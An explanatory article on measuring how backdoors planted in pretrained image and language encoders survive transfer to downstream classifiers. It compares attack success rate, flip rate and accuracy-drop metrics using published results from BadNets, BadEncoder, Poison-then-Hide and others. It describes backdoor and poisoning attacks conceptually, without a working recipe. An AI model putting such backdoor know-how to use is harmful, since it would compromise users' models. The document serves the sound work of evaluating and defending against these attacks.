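# Measuring how well a backdoor in a pretrained model reaches downstream classifiers

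## What happens to a backdoor when a pretrained model gets new labels

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that makes a machine-learning model misbehave when an input contains a pattern chosen by an attacker, called the trigger. The model behaves normally on other inputs. The trigger might be a small patch in the corner of a photograph, a rare word in a sentence, or a siren in the background of a recording. A triggered input is a test input with the trigger added, and the target class is the class that the attacker wants the model to assign to triggered inputs. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave an early example, a street-sign classifier that classified a stop sign as a speed limit sign when the sign carried a particular sticker.

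Many people who need a classifier download a pretrained model, which somebody else has trained on a large general dataset, and adapt it to their own task with a modest amount of labelled data. The result is a downstream classifier. *Secure Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone can upload a model to a public repository such as Hugging Face. A downloaded model may therefore carry a backdoor that its new owner doesn't know about. It is harder to establish whether the backdoor works, and how well, in the adapted model than in the original.

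### Encoder, head and adaptation

An image classifier can be divided into an encoder and a head. The encoder takes an image and returns a feature vector, a list of numbers that summarises the image. The head, usually one layer or a few, turns the feature vector into a probability for each of the C classes in the user's task. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability. Zhang and colleagues write the classifier as h(x) = f(g(x)), where g is the encoder and f is the head.

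*Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual way to adapt a network of N layers. The user copies the first N − 1 layers, adds a new final layer with one output for each class of the new task, and trains the result on the new data while holding the first K layers fixed. If K = N − 1, training updates only the new final layer (the head), and the features are frozen. If K = 0, training updates every layer, which is full fine-tuning. Chilamkurthy's official tutorial for PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, presents these two extremes as the major options.

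Studies of backdoors make different assumptions about how the user adapts the encoder. Zhang and colleagues assume a user with little computing power who freezes the encoder or adjusts it only slightly. *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) assumes full fine-tuning, as does *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026), which notes that full fine-tuning remains common for image encoders of moderate size and in specialised fields. Some methods fall in between, such as LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights. In one run by Jin and colleagues, it updated 2.54% of the parameters. The choice matters a good deal for measurement, because a triggered image yields the same feature vector before and after adaptation if the encoder is frozen, but may yield a different one after full fine-tuning.

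Some downstream classifiers have no trained head. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) describes how this works with CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on pairs of images and texts. The user writes a sentence for each class ("A photo of a dog"), a text encoder turns each sentence into a feature vector, and the classifier picks the class whose vector is closest to the image's. Here too, the user chooses the labels, not whoever released the model.

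### Why transfer makes measurement hard

A model pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories, ends in a layer with 1,000 outputs. Someone who wants to sort pictures into four classes discards that layer. This also removes an ordinary backdoor, which, as Yao and colleagues explain, ties the trigger to an output of the final layer. Any backdoor that survives must be in the features computed by the remaining layers, the encoder. Because the encoder doesn't output labels, a tester can only count labels after someone adds a new final layer, or head, and must test each head separately.

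Finding no backdoor in a released model is also weak evidence that a classifier fine-tuned from it will have none. Jin and colleagues' attack suppresses the backdoor before release in a way that lets the user's own fine-tuning restore it, even on entirely clean data.

The new label set may also lack the attacker's class, or give it a slightly different meaning. For this reason, when Jin and colleagues moved between two collections of aerial images, RESISC and UC Merced, they chose "parking lot" as their target, a class that both collections contain and that looks much the same in each. An attacker who has to guess how someone else will use the model can't be sure that the new labels will include a matching class.

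When a network trains on new data, its weights change and it can lose what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Wang and colleagues argue that backdoors with handmade triggers are especially vulnerable to this, because the trigger never occurs in the user's data and so the new training doesn't reinforce the old association.

Together, these changes make a low count of images classified as the attacker's target ambiguous. Suppose an attacker wanted triggered images to be classified as trucks, and almost none are. The user's task may have no truck class, or fine-tuning may have erased the response to the trigger. It may also be that the encoder still sends every triggered image to the same region of feature space, but the new head labels that region "horse". In that case the backdoor has survived completely, and counting only trucks would miss it.

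### Three attacker aims

What counts as success depends on what the attacker was after, and attacks on pretrained models pursue three quite different aims.

Some attackers name a class that they expect to find in the downstream task. Jia and colleagues formalise this as a list of pairs, each made up of a downstream task and a class within it (such as traffic-sign recognition and "stop sign"), with a separate trigger for each pair. The class must exist in the downstream task, but it need not exist in the pretrained model. The Latent Backdoor attack of Yao and colleagues, for example, targets a label that only the user will add. Jin and colleagues say that their attacker must anticipate the family of tasks and the meaning of the target class well enough to collect some suitable images, such as chest X-rays with pneumonia if the eventual application is pneumonia detection. They claim no transfer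 to unrelated tasks. Wang and colleagues call their attack task-agnostic, but their definition of success applies only "when the target class is included in the downstream task". For a named class, the natural measure is the number of triggered inputs that the downstream classifier assigns to it.

Other attackers choose the feature vector that the trigger produces instead of choosing the label. In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021) train a language model so that any text with the trigger produces the same predefined feature vector. The head therefore returns the same label for every text with the trigger. Nobody can know in advance which label that will be, because the head changes with the dataset, the random start and the fine-tuning run. The attacker finds out by querying the finished system. If the system is a spam filter, for example, the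 attacker looks for a trigger that produces the label "not spam".

Counting predictions for one class chosen beforehand can overstate or understate the success of such an attack. The tester has to first find which label the trigger has landed on, or else measure how concentrated the predictions for triggered inputs are on any single label. That label may also not be the one the attacker wanted. When Wang and colleagues plotted the predefined vectors of one earlier attack against the images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, none of the vectors fell on the dog class, which they had picked as the target.

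Researchers do not always agree on how to classify such attacks. In *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) report the success of their fixed-vector attack, NeuBA, separately for each class, whereas Jin and colleagues treat NeuBA as an untargeted attack and count every triggered image that the classifier gets wrong. Both measures are called attack success rate, but their figures are not comparable.

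The remaining aim is mere loss of accuracy. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BadPre*, use the common term, an untargeted attack, for one in which the model predicts any label but the correct one. Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026), in *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, argue that this is the realistic aim when the downstream task is unknown, since no target label would make sense across all the tasks that a user might choose. They tested nine tasks on models for sound, and in one of them, speech recognition, the output is a transcript and there is no class to aim at. (In that field the abbreviation ASR means automatic speech recognition. In most of the backdoor literature it means attack success rate.)

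Here the measure is the drop in performance when the trigger is present. However, some triggers would cause a drop even without a backdoor, as very loud music would in any speech recogniser. Yun and colleagues therefore admit only triggers that do little harm to classifiers built on the original, clean model. A tester also needs a clean control, which is a downstream classifier built in the same way on a pretrained model without a backdoor and tested with the same trigger. The control is useful for the other aims as well, because a trigger can also push a clean classifier towards a particular label.

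The right measure depends on the attack's aim, not its technique. Yun and colleagues, like Shen and colleagues, drive triggered inputs towards a fixed vector. They do this because a constant contains no information about the input, so any task that relies on it will suffer. They are not interested in which label, if any, the constant leads to.

### One record per test input

Different as these aims are, nearly all the measures come from the same raw material. The tester runs every test input through the downstream classifier twice, once as it is and once with the trigger, and writes down three things:

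- the true label,
- the prediction without the trigger,
- the prediction with the trigger.

The true label identifies inputs that already belong to the target class, so they can be excluded. Comparing predictions with and without the trigger separates the inputs whose predictions the trigger changed from those the classifier already got wrong. Both success measures that Jin and colleagues report need only the true label, these two predictions, and the name of the target class. Measuring how concentrated the predictions are on one label doesn't require the true labels.

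More elaborate tests use more than one record of the same kind. A clean control adds a second record for the same inputs. Testing trigger strength requires a new record at each strength, and testing whether the backdoor survives fine-tuning requires one at each stage.

Keeping the record input by input is useful because totals lose information. If a classifier labels 100 images "truck" without the trigger and 310 with it, we cannot tell from the totals whether the original 100 are among the 310.

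Suppose a user adapts a backdoored encoder to classify photographs as cat, dog, horse or truck, and the attacker's target class is truck. The test set has 100 images of each class. Without the trigger, the classifier labels 90 images of each class correctly and predicts each label 100 times. These predictions include 10 images of other classes labeled "truck".

With the trigger, the classifier labels 20 of the 100 images in each non-truck class correctly, 5 as each of the other two non-truck classes, and 70 as "truck". Those 70 include the 10 that it had already mistaken for trucks without the trigger. It also labels all 100 real trucks correctly, including the 10 that it had got wrong without the trigger.

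| True class | Images | Right without trigger | Predicted cat with trigger | Predicted dog with trigger | Predicted horse with trigger | Predicted truck with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 100 | 90 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 70 |
| Dog | 100 | 90 | 5 | 20 | 5 | 70 |
| Horse | 100 | 90 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 70 |
| Truck | 100 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| All images | 400 | 360 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 310 |

The clean control in this example is a second classifier that the user trained on the same data, with the same kind of head, but on an encoder without a backdoor. It classifies 90% of the 400 images correctly without the trigger and 85% with it. Of the 300 triggered images that do not show trucks, it labels 30 "truck". An effect of that size can occur without an attack, because a patch that covers part of an animal can be enough to make a clean classifier mislabel the image.

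## Attack success rate when the target class is present

If the downstream task includes the attacker's target class, testers nearly always report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs that the downstream classifier assigns to that class. This definition doesn't specify whether to include test images that already belong to the target class, and researchers differ on this. If the target class is "truck" and the classifier labels a triggered photograph of a truck "truck", the prediction is correct, and it would probably have been correct without a backdoor. In a task with only two classes, counting such predictions as successes can give a backdoor that does nothing an ASR of about 50%.

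### Three ways of counting

Jin and colleagues give a formula for what they call the conventional ASR. Write f for the downstream classifier, xᵢ for one of the N test images, δ for the trigger and t for the target class. With # standing for "the number of", the formula is

ASR = #{i : f(xᵢ + δ) = t} / N

Every test image counts here, including those whose true label is t.

A tester can also remove the target class before adding the trigger. Kurita and colleagues (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, did this for classifiers of sentiment, toxic language and spam. They took all the held-out sentences whose label was not the target class, inserted the trigger words, and counted how many the classifier then assigned to the target class. For an attacker who wants positive reviews to come out as negative, their "label flip rate" is

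LFR = #(positive instances classified as negative) / #(positive instances)

The name "attack success rate" is a little misleading, because the formula doesn't require that the trigger changed the prediction. A positive review that the classifier would have called negative without the trigger also counts as a success. In one test, even a model without a backdoor scored 4.2%.

Jin and colleagues add the missing check in a stricter measure, the flip rate. With yᵢ for the true label of image i, it is

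flip rate = #{i : yᵢ ≠ t, f(xᵢ) ≠ t, f(xᵢ + δ) = t} / #{i : yᵢ ≠ t}

An image now counts as a success only if it doesn't belong to the target class, the classifier doesn't assign it to that class without the trigger, and the classifier does so with the trigger. The denominator is the number of all images from outside the target class, including those the classifier already mistakes for the target without the trigger, which can't count as successes.

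In the truck example, the classifier labels 310 of the 400 triggered images "truck". Of these, 100 are trucks, and the other 210 are among the 300 images of other classes. The classifier already labels 10 of those 210 "truck" without the trigger, so the trigger changed the prediction for 200 images.

| Measure | Images counted as successes | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR over all images | 310 | 400 | 77.5% |
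| ASR without truck images | 210 | 300 | 70.0% |
| Flip rate | 200 | 300 | 66.7% |

A tester who also removed the ten earlier mistakes from the denominator would get 200/290, or 69.0%. That number is sensible too, but it isn't Jin and colleagues' flip rate.

Checking the earlier prediction may change the result by only three or four points, but it matters far more when the classifier is broken. Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *BADBONE*, study visual prompt learning, in which the user leaves the pretrained model unchanged and trains a border of pixels to put around each image. In one experiment they trained the backdoored model on triggered images alone. Its ASR on CIFAR-10 was 100%, but its accuracy on ordinary images was 10.48%. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a classifier that gave every image the same label would get 10% right. If that is what happened, the classifier was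 already assigning nearly every image to the target class before the trigger was added, and the flip rate would have been close to zero.

### How the target class raises the score

Simple algebra shows how much the images of the target class add to the conventional ASR. Let p be the target class's share of the test set, and let r be the success rate on the remaining images. Assume that images of the target class stay put, meaning that the classifier still assigns them to that class when they carry the trigger. Out of N images, pN then count as successes automatically. The other (1 − p)N contribute a share r. Adding the two and dividing by N gives

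ASR = p + (1 − p)r

For the trucks, p is 0.25 and r is 0.70, and 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.775, as in the table.

If the backdoor has no effect, r is zero and the ASR equals p. When all classes are equally common, the ASR is then 50% with two classes, 10% with ten, 2.2% with 45, and 0.1% with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

Published results follow this pattern closely. Jin and colleagues applied the older Latent Backdoor attack to a ResNet50, a common image encoder, and then fine-tuned every layer. The attack had an ASR of 50.66% on tissue images with two classes and 2.26% on the aerial photographs of RESISC, which has 45 classes. The formula suggests that the backdoor transferred to neither dataset, so the gap between the two figures isn't evidence that it transfers better to medical images.

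Subtracting r from both sides gives the size of the inflation:

ASR − r = p(1 − r)

The inflation shrinks as the number of classes grows, because p shrinks. It also shrinks as the attack gets stronger, whatever the number of classes. An attack that succeeds on 99% of the images outside the target class has an ASR of 99.5% on a balanced two-class task, a difference too small to mislead. So the choice of denominator hardly affects the results that Wang and colleagues report for their own attack, most of which are above 98%. It does affect the results of weak attacks on tasks with few classes, and these are often the baselines that a new attack has to beat.

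The same formula explains why attacks look more alike on such tasks. If two attacks differ by 20 points in r, their ASRs differ by 20(1 − p) points, or 10 points when there are two equal classes.

Classes in real datasets are seldom equal in size, so 1/C, where C is the number of classes, is only a first guess at p. Jin and colleagues' results on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, allow a better estimate. Their target class was the digit 2. Without the trigger, the classifier labelled 15.83% of the test images "2", and it was right 97.37% of the time, so the digit must make up considerably more than a tenth of the test set. With 15.83% for p and the measured flip rate of 45.22% for r, the formula predicts an ASR of 53.9%, compared with the 54.10% they measured.

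Fine-tuning the same backdoored encoders on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, gave an ASR of 10.37% and a flip rate of 0.04%. Without the trigger, the classifier already labelled 10.32% of the images "2", so almost all of the ASR came from ordinary recognition of the digit.

Jin and colleagues also report the net increase, which is the share of images assigned to the target class with the trigger minus the share without it. On MNIST it was 0.04 percentage points. In the truck example, the classifier labels 100 of the 400 images "truck" without the trigger (90 trucks and 10 animals) and 310 with it, an increase of 210 images, or 52.5 points. These are the 200 animals that the trigger moved into the class and the ten trucks that the classifier got right only with the trigger. The net increase can be computed from totals alone, but an image that leaves the target class cancels one that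 enters it.

A reader who has only a conventional ASR can rearrange the formula to r = (ASR − p)/(1 − p) and recover the rate on the other images. This works if the class sizes are known and the classifier still assigns images of the target class to that class when the trigger is added.

### The two measures on the same classifiers

Jin and colleagues computed both measures for their own attack, Poison-then-Hide, and for earlier attacks, on two tasks with very different numbers of classes. The results below are for ResNet50 encoders pretrained on ImageNet and then fully fine-tuned on clean data.

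Camelyon17 consists of small microscope images of lymph-node tissue from several hospitals, and the classifier decides whether each one contains a tumor. The target class was "no tumor", chosen because a missed diagnosis can delay treatment. The classifier was fine-tuned on images from three hospitals and tested on images from a fourth hospital. UC Merced has 21 classes of aerial photographs, and the target class was "parking lot". The attacker prepared the backdoor with images from RESISC, and the user fine-tuned and tested the classifier on UC Merced.

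Each figure is a percentage averaged over five training runs with different random seeds, and the ± values give 95% confidence intervals. Like Poison-then-Hide, two of the earlier attacks, FAB (Finetuning-Activated Backdoor) and Hibernated Backdoor, plant a dormant backdoor that fine-tuning is supposed to activate. The table omits NeuBA, whose "ASR" in this comparison counts every misclassified image.

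| Attack | Camelyon17, ASR | Camelyon17, flip rate | UC Merced, ASR | UC Merced, flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison-then-Hide | 91.94 ± 7.24 | 71.81 ± 12.26 | 94.11 ± 1.20 | 87.46 ± 1.55 |
| Hibernated | 88.34 ± 9.16 | 63.26 ± 16.18 | 18.99 ± 8.85 | 12.33 ± 7.46 |
| FAB | 87.75 ± 8.47 | 58.34 ± 18.17 | 25.31 ± 8.38 | 17.93 ± 6.58 |
| Latent | 57.02 ± 9.18 | 1.89 ± 0.72 | 5.43 ± 0.33 | 0.14 ± 0.06 |

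The flip rate for the Latent attack on Camelyon17 shows that the trigger changed fewer than 2% of the tumor images to "no tumor", although an ASR of 57% could be mistaken for a backdoor that survived in weakened form.

If the two classes are equally common in the test hospital, an ASR of 57.02% corresponds to an r of about 14%, so counting the healthy tissue accounts for 43 of the other 55 points. The remaining 12 points come from tumor images that the classifier already called "no tumor" without the trigger. That many errors is plausible for a classifier with 83.34% accuracy on an unfamiliar hospital. It would also explain why the ASR varied so much between seeds while the flip rate barely changed, since most of the variation would be in the classifier's ordinary error rate.

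The same calculation for Poison-then-Hide gives an r of about 84%. Of the 20-point gap between its ASR and its flip rate, 8 points come from the healthy tissue and 12 again come from tumors the classifier was missing anyway.

On UC Merced, the Latent attack's two scores differ by only about five points. Most of that difference is due to the target class making up 4.8% of the images, since the dataset has 21 classes of equal size.

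The denominator explains little of the nearly seven-point gap for Poison-then-Hide on UC Merced, since by the formula, counting the parking lots should add only 0.3 points to a score this high. The rest must come from images of other places that the classifier labelled "parking lot" even without the trigger, about 6% of the test set. Since the classifier got 11% of the test images wrong, these images would have to make up more than half of its errors. Planting the backdoor may have biased the classifier toward the label "parking lot".

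The same subtraction doesn't work for CLIP encoders, though. Poison-then-Hide had an ASR of 61.04% and a flip rate of 48.91% on UC Merced. The difference implies that the classifier mistook at least 9.7% of the test images for parking lots without the trigger, but its total error rate was 7.7%. With equal class sizes, those three averages can't all describe the same predictions. The discrepancy is small compared with the differences between attacks, but it is a reason not to read much into a few percentage points of flip rate.

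Poison-then-Hide ranks first on both tasks by both ASR and flip rate, but its margin depends on the measure. On Camelyon17 it leads Hibernated by 3.6 points of ASR and 8.55 points of flip rate, roughly the doubling that the formula predicts for two equal classes. Because the confidence intervals overlap heavily on both measures, Jin and colleagues also compared the attacks over ten paired runs. They found an average ASR lead of 3.56 points, which was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0176). UC Merced doesn't need a paired comparison, because Poison-then-Hide has a flip rate of 87.46% there and the best earlier attack has 17.93%.

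### What the flip rate leaves out

The flip rate usually can't reach 100%, because its denominator includes images that the classifier already mistakes for the target class. In the truck example, the ceiling is 290/300, or 96.7%. The ceiling can be much lower for a poor classifier, so a low flip rate can result from a poor classifier as well as from a weak backdoor. If the classifier already labeled 12% of the tumor images in Camelyon17 "no tumor", a trigger could have flipped at most 88% of them, and the 71.81% for Poison-then-Hide should be compared with that maximum.

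The flip rate also contains no information about what the trigger does to images of the target class itself. Usually this matters little, but the assumption that they stay put can fail. Jin and colleagues repeated the Camelyon17 test with DINOv2, another pretrained image encoder. There the Latent attack had a flip rate of 2.49% and a conventional ASR of only 33.87%, although the classifier was right on 98.50% of ordinary images. If half the images show healthy tissue, the ASR could not have fallen below 50% unless the trigger drove some of them out of the target class. To allow for this, let s be the share of triggered target-class images that keep their label. The formula becomes

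ASR = ps + (1 − p)r

With p at one half and r near the flip rate, s is about 65%. The trigger apparently made the classifier label roughly a third of the healthy samples as tumors, the opposite of what the attacker wanted. A reader who saw only the flip rate would think the trigger had almost no effect.

The flip rate also excludes errors where the classifier picks a wrong class other than the target, such as the 30 animals in the truck example that it labels as the wrong animal with the trigger. If a trigger made the classifier label all 300 animal images as the wrong animal, the flip rate would be zero. Yet a cat that the classifier labels a dog without the trigger and a truck with it counts as a full success, even though both labels are wrong.

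The flip rate measures the effect of adding the trigger, which is not quite the same as the effect of the backdoor, and separating the two requires a clean control.

### Which denominator recent papers use

Few recent papers state the denominator as explicitly as Jin and colleagues do. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) does, defining ASR as the fraction of triggered test samples "from non-target classes" that the model assigns to the target class. Kurita and colleagues use the same denominator but a less common name for the metric.

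Other definitions are looser and could include or exclude the target class. Yang and colleagues measure ASR "on a triggered test dataset". *BackdoorIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting triggered images at the input of a pretrained encoder, describes it as "model performance on backdoor samples". Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, call it "the success rate of backdoor attacks".

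The ASR of a failed attack sometimes shows whether the tester counted images of the target class. Yang and colleagues ran one version of their procedure without any triggered images in the training data, so there was no backdoor. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.04% and the ASR was 10.24%. A classifier that mislabels 7% of images and spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong labels would assign less than 1% of the images from other classes to the target class. An ASR of about 10% is expected if the tester included images of the target class, and is very hard to explain otherwise.

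A similar inference applies to *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026), which studies whether model owners could use backdoors as ownership marks. Most of its classifiers were about 80% accurate. With the target class excluded, such a classifier would have an ASR of about 2% if it ignored the trigger and spread its errors evenly, but the paper treats an ASR of around 10% on CIFAR-10 as the "random baseline".

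In the study, the SSL-Backdoor attack had an ASR of about 13% to 39%, depending on how the encoder was pretrained. If the study did count all the images, the ASR on images outside the target class would be about 3% to 32%, so the attack would still have a real effect at the top of that range but almost none at the bottom.

Wang and colleagues define ASR as the proportion of triggered samples that the classifier assigns to the target class, but their failed attacks don't show clearly whether those samples include images from the target class itself. They test BadEncoder, an earlier attack, as a baseline on CIFAR-10. With a ResNet-18 encoder, its ASR is 9.81%, about what a failed backdoor would score if target-class images were counted, since they make up a tenth of the dataset. With ViT-B/16, an encoder of a different design, its ASR is 0.09%. If target-class images were counted there too,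 the trigger must have moved about 99% of them into other classes, even though the classifier was 97.85% accurate on ordinary images. If they weren't counted, 0.09% is consistent with a failed backdoor, but the ResNet-18 trigger must then have moved nearly a tenth of the other images into the target class, and the closeness to 10% is a coincidence.

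## Accuracy loss and the comparison with a clean model

ASR and the flip rate both require a target class. If the attack is untargeted, or the tester doesn't know the target, the tester can compare the predictions with the true labels instead.

### Measures that need no target

With the same symbols as before, and yᵢ for the true label of image i, the accuracy on triggered inputs is

triggered accuracy = #{i : f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ} / N

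The misclassification rate is one minus the triggered accuracy. The fall in accuracy is the clean accuracy (the accuracy on the same images without the trigger) minus the triggered accuracy.

In the truck example, the backdoored classifier gets 360 of the 400 images right without the trigger and 160 right with it (20 cats, 20 dogs, 20 horses and 100 trucks). The trigger lowers its accuracy by 50 points, from 90% to 40%, so its misclassification rate with the trigger is 60%.

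The misclassification rate includes mistakes that the classifier would have made anyway, so NeuBA's score in the comparison by Jin and colleagues can mislead. With a ResNet50 encoder, the Camelyon17 classifier got 15.66% of the triggered images and 15.61% of the ordinary images wrong, so the trigger lowered its accuracy by 0.05 percentage points. On UC Merced, the two error rates were 12.71% and 12.30%, so the attack had almost no effect on that task either.

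The fall in accuracy excludes ordinary mistakes, but it lets gains in correct predictions offset losses. In the truck example, the animals lose 210 correct predictions and the trucks gain 10, so the net loss is 200. A backdoor with a single target class can't reduce accuracy to zero, because images of that class are still classified correctly. If the classifier labelled every triggered image a truck, it would be right 25% of the time, and accuracy would fall by 65 points. An untargeted attack that made every prediction wrong would lower accuracy by 90 points on the same test set.

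### What the trigger does without a backdoor

Gu and colleagues measured how much a patch by itself lowers accuracy, using American traffic signs and a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The square lowered the accuracy of a network without a backdoor from 90.0% to 82.0%, and its accuracy on speed-limit signs from 88.3% to 72.6%. When they trained a network to give signs with the square a random wrong label, the square lowered its accuracy from 86.4% to 1.3%.

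With a gap that wide, the control hardly changes the conclusion. After transfer the backdoor's effect is often much smaller, and the damage done by the patch itself can make up a large part of the total. The tester therefore has to measure the fall in a clean control too, and subtract it. Let a and a′ be the backdoored classifier's accuracy without and with the trigger, and c and c′ the control's. Then

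net fall = (a − a′) − (c − c′)

In the truck example the control drops from 90% to 85%, so the net fall is 50 − 5 = 45 points.

### From American to Swedish traffic signs

Gu and colleagues used a clean model as a control in one of the earliest transfer experiments. Their American network sorted signs into three classes, and an imagined user wanted to sort Swedish signs into five. The user kept the convolutional layers, which extract the features, and retrained the three layers after them from scratch on clean Swedish images. Gu and colleagues did this with both the backdoored American network and a clean one. They counted the attack as successful if the Swedish classifier built from the backdoored network was accurate on ordinary signs and inaccurate on signs with the trigger.

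| Swedish class | Control, without → with trigger (%) | Fall | Backdoored, without → with trigger (%) | Fall | Net fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 69.5 → 71.9 | −2.4 | 74.0 → 62.4 | 11.6 | 14.0 |
| Mandatory | 55.3 → 50.5 | 4.8 | 69.0 → 46.7 | 22.3 | 17.5 |
| Prohibitory | 89.7 → 85.4 | 4.3 | 85.8 → 77.5 | 8.3 | 4.0 |
| Warning | 68.1 → 50.8 | 17.3 | 63.5 → 40.9 | 22.6 | 5.3 |
| Other | 59.3 → 56.9 | 2.4 | 61.4 → 44.2 | 17.2 | 14.8 |
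| All signs | 72.7 → 70.2 | 2.5 | 74.9 → 61.6 | 13.3 | 10.8 |

Over all signs, the control accounts for only 2.5 of the 13.3 points lost, so most of the loss comes from the backdoor. The control matters more for individual classes. Warning signs lose the most accuracy in the backdoored network, 22.6 points, but they also lose 17.3 points in the control, which leaves 5.3 for the backdoor. Mandatory signs lose almost as much in the backdoored network, and the backdoor accounts for 17.5 points of that loss.

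The overall figures also don't show how sensitive accuracy on warning signs is. With the five classes weighted equally, the control's average fall is 5.3 points, about twice the 2.5 in the last row. Warning signs are presumably a small part of the test set. A test set with more of them would give a larger fall for both networks, but the net fall would change less. With equal weights, the net fall is 11.1 points.

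The abstract of the same paper gives a larger effect, a 25% drop in accuracy. That number belongs to a strengthened attack, in which Gu and colleagues amplified the neurons that respond to the trigger by a factor of 20 before release. The Swedish classifier then had 68.3% accuracy on ordinary signs and 45.1% on triggered ones. There are three ways to state the loss:

- 25.1 points below the control's accuracy on triggered signs (70.2 − 45.1), which seems to be the source of the 25%,
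- 23.2 points below the same network's accuracy on ordinary signs (68.3 − 45.1),
- 20.7 points of net fall (23.2 − 2.5).

The figures differ because the amplification also made the network worse at classifying ordinary signs. At higher factors, this general loss accounts for most of the drop in triggered accuracy. Raising the factor from 50 to 100 lowered triggered accuracy from 34.3% to 30.8%, but accuracy on ordinary signs dropped nearly as much, from 62.4% to 59.4%, so the gap between the two grew by only half a point.

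### When the control starts from a different accuracy

Many papers compare only the two classifiers' accuracies on triggered inputs, without accounting for each classifier's accuracy on ordinary inputs. The gap between the triggered accuracies equals the net fall if the two classifiers are equally accurate on ordinary inputs. In the truck example, both start at 90%, so the gap of 85 − 40 = 45 points is the same as the net fall.

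Yang and colleagues report ASR for their targeted attacks and the misclassification rate for their untargeted ones, each with the clean model's result on the same triggered images in brackets. Their untargeted attack on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten classes, had a misclassification rate of 93.16% with a ResNet18 model, compared with 26.68% for the clean model. They describe this as an improvement of 66.48 points.

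The backdoored classifier was right on 95.20% of the ordinary images, and the control on only 76.68%. To plant the backdoor, Yang and colleagues had also trained the model on clean images from the user's task, which made it better at that task. The trigger cut the backdoored classifier's accuracy to 6.84% and the control's to 73.32%, so the backdoored classifier lost 85.0 points more than the control. Comparing only their misclassification rates on images with the trigger understates this effect by 18.5 points.

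The gap between the backdoored classifier and the control can also overstate the trigger's effect. In another run, they prepared the untargeted backdoor with STL-10 images, and the user's task was CIFAR-10. On images with the trigger, the misclassification rate was 74.74%, against 50.88% for the control, a gap of 23.9 points. But the backdoored classifier also made more errors on ordinary images, 53.42% against 45.90%. Subtracting each classifier's error rate on ordinary images reduces the gap to 16.3 points, about two thirds of its original size.

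Even the net fall is a fair measure of the backdoor's effect only if the trigger would have done the same damage to both classifiers without a backdoor. That assumption is less safe when one classifier is much better at the task. A better control would be a model given the same extra training on clean data but no triggered images. Yang and colleagues come close to this in the run, mentioned earlier, that left triggered images out of the training. Its ASR on CIFAR-10 was 10.24%, compared with 17.02% for the ordinary control, which was built on the original model. Some of the clean classifier's tendency to label triggered images "automobile", the target class, apparently went away once the classifier was better at the task.

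### Performance drop on different scales

Chen and colleagues tested BadPre on ten language tasks, some of which don't use accuracy as their score. They inserted trigger words into the test sentences, ran both a backdoored and a clean downstream model on them, and divided the difference by the clean model's score:

relative drop = (c′ − a′) / c′

where c′ and a′ now stand for whatever score the task uses. The drop was 44.40% on SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, 60.65% on one version of MNLI, which asks how two sentences are logically related, and 100% on CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is acceptable English.

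With the trigger present, the backdoored model did about as well as guessing on all three tasks, although CoLA looks by far the worst hit. Its accuracy was 51.26% on SST-2, which has two labels, and 33.02% on MNLI, which has three. CoLA uses the Matthews correlation, which is zero for guessing, and the model scored zero. Dividing each drop by c′ minus the score for guessing would put all three drops between 97% and about 100%.

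The CoLA result also shows why the control needs a test without the trigger. The clean model scored 54.17 on ordinary sentences and 32.30 on triggered ones, although Chen and colleagues write that the trigger doesn't affect the clean model, which is close to true for most tasks. A stray nonsense word can make a good sentence unacceptable, so the changed answers may have been correct. The backdoored model's score fell from 54.18 to zero, but the trigger would have lowered it by about 22 points even without a backdoor.

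### A baseline for the attack success rate

The same comparison works for a named target. Jia and colleagues report a baseline ASR (ASR-B), which is the share of triggered test images that the clean downstream classifier assigns to the target class. This is the success rate the attacker would have if nobody had tampered with the encoder.

They pretrained encoders on CIFAR-10 or STL-10, planted a backdoor in them, and trained a head on frozen features for each of three other datasets. One of these, GTSRB, contains traffic signs in 43 classes, and the other datasets have ten classes each.

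| Pretraining data | Downstream task | Baseline ASR (%) | ASR (%) | Plain difference (points) | Rescaled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 2.79 | 98.64 | 95.85 | 98.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 37.53 | 99.14 | 61.61 | 98.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 10.38 | 99.73 | 89.35 | 99.7 |
| STL-10 | GTSRB | 1.67 | 95.04 | 93.37 | 95.0 |
| STL-10 | SVHN | 46.11 | 97.64 | 51.53 | 95.6 |
| STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | 12.30 | 98.51 | 86.21 | 98.3 |

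On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, a clean encoder already gives the attacker a success rate of 37.53%. Jia and colleagues explain that the dataset is unbalanced and their target, the digit 1, is the most common class.

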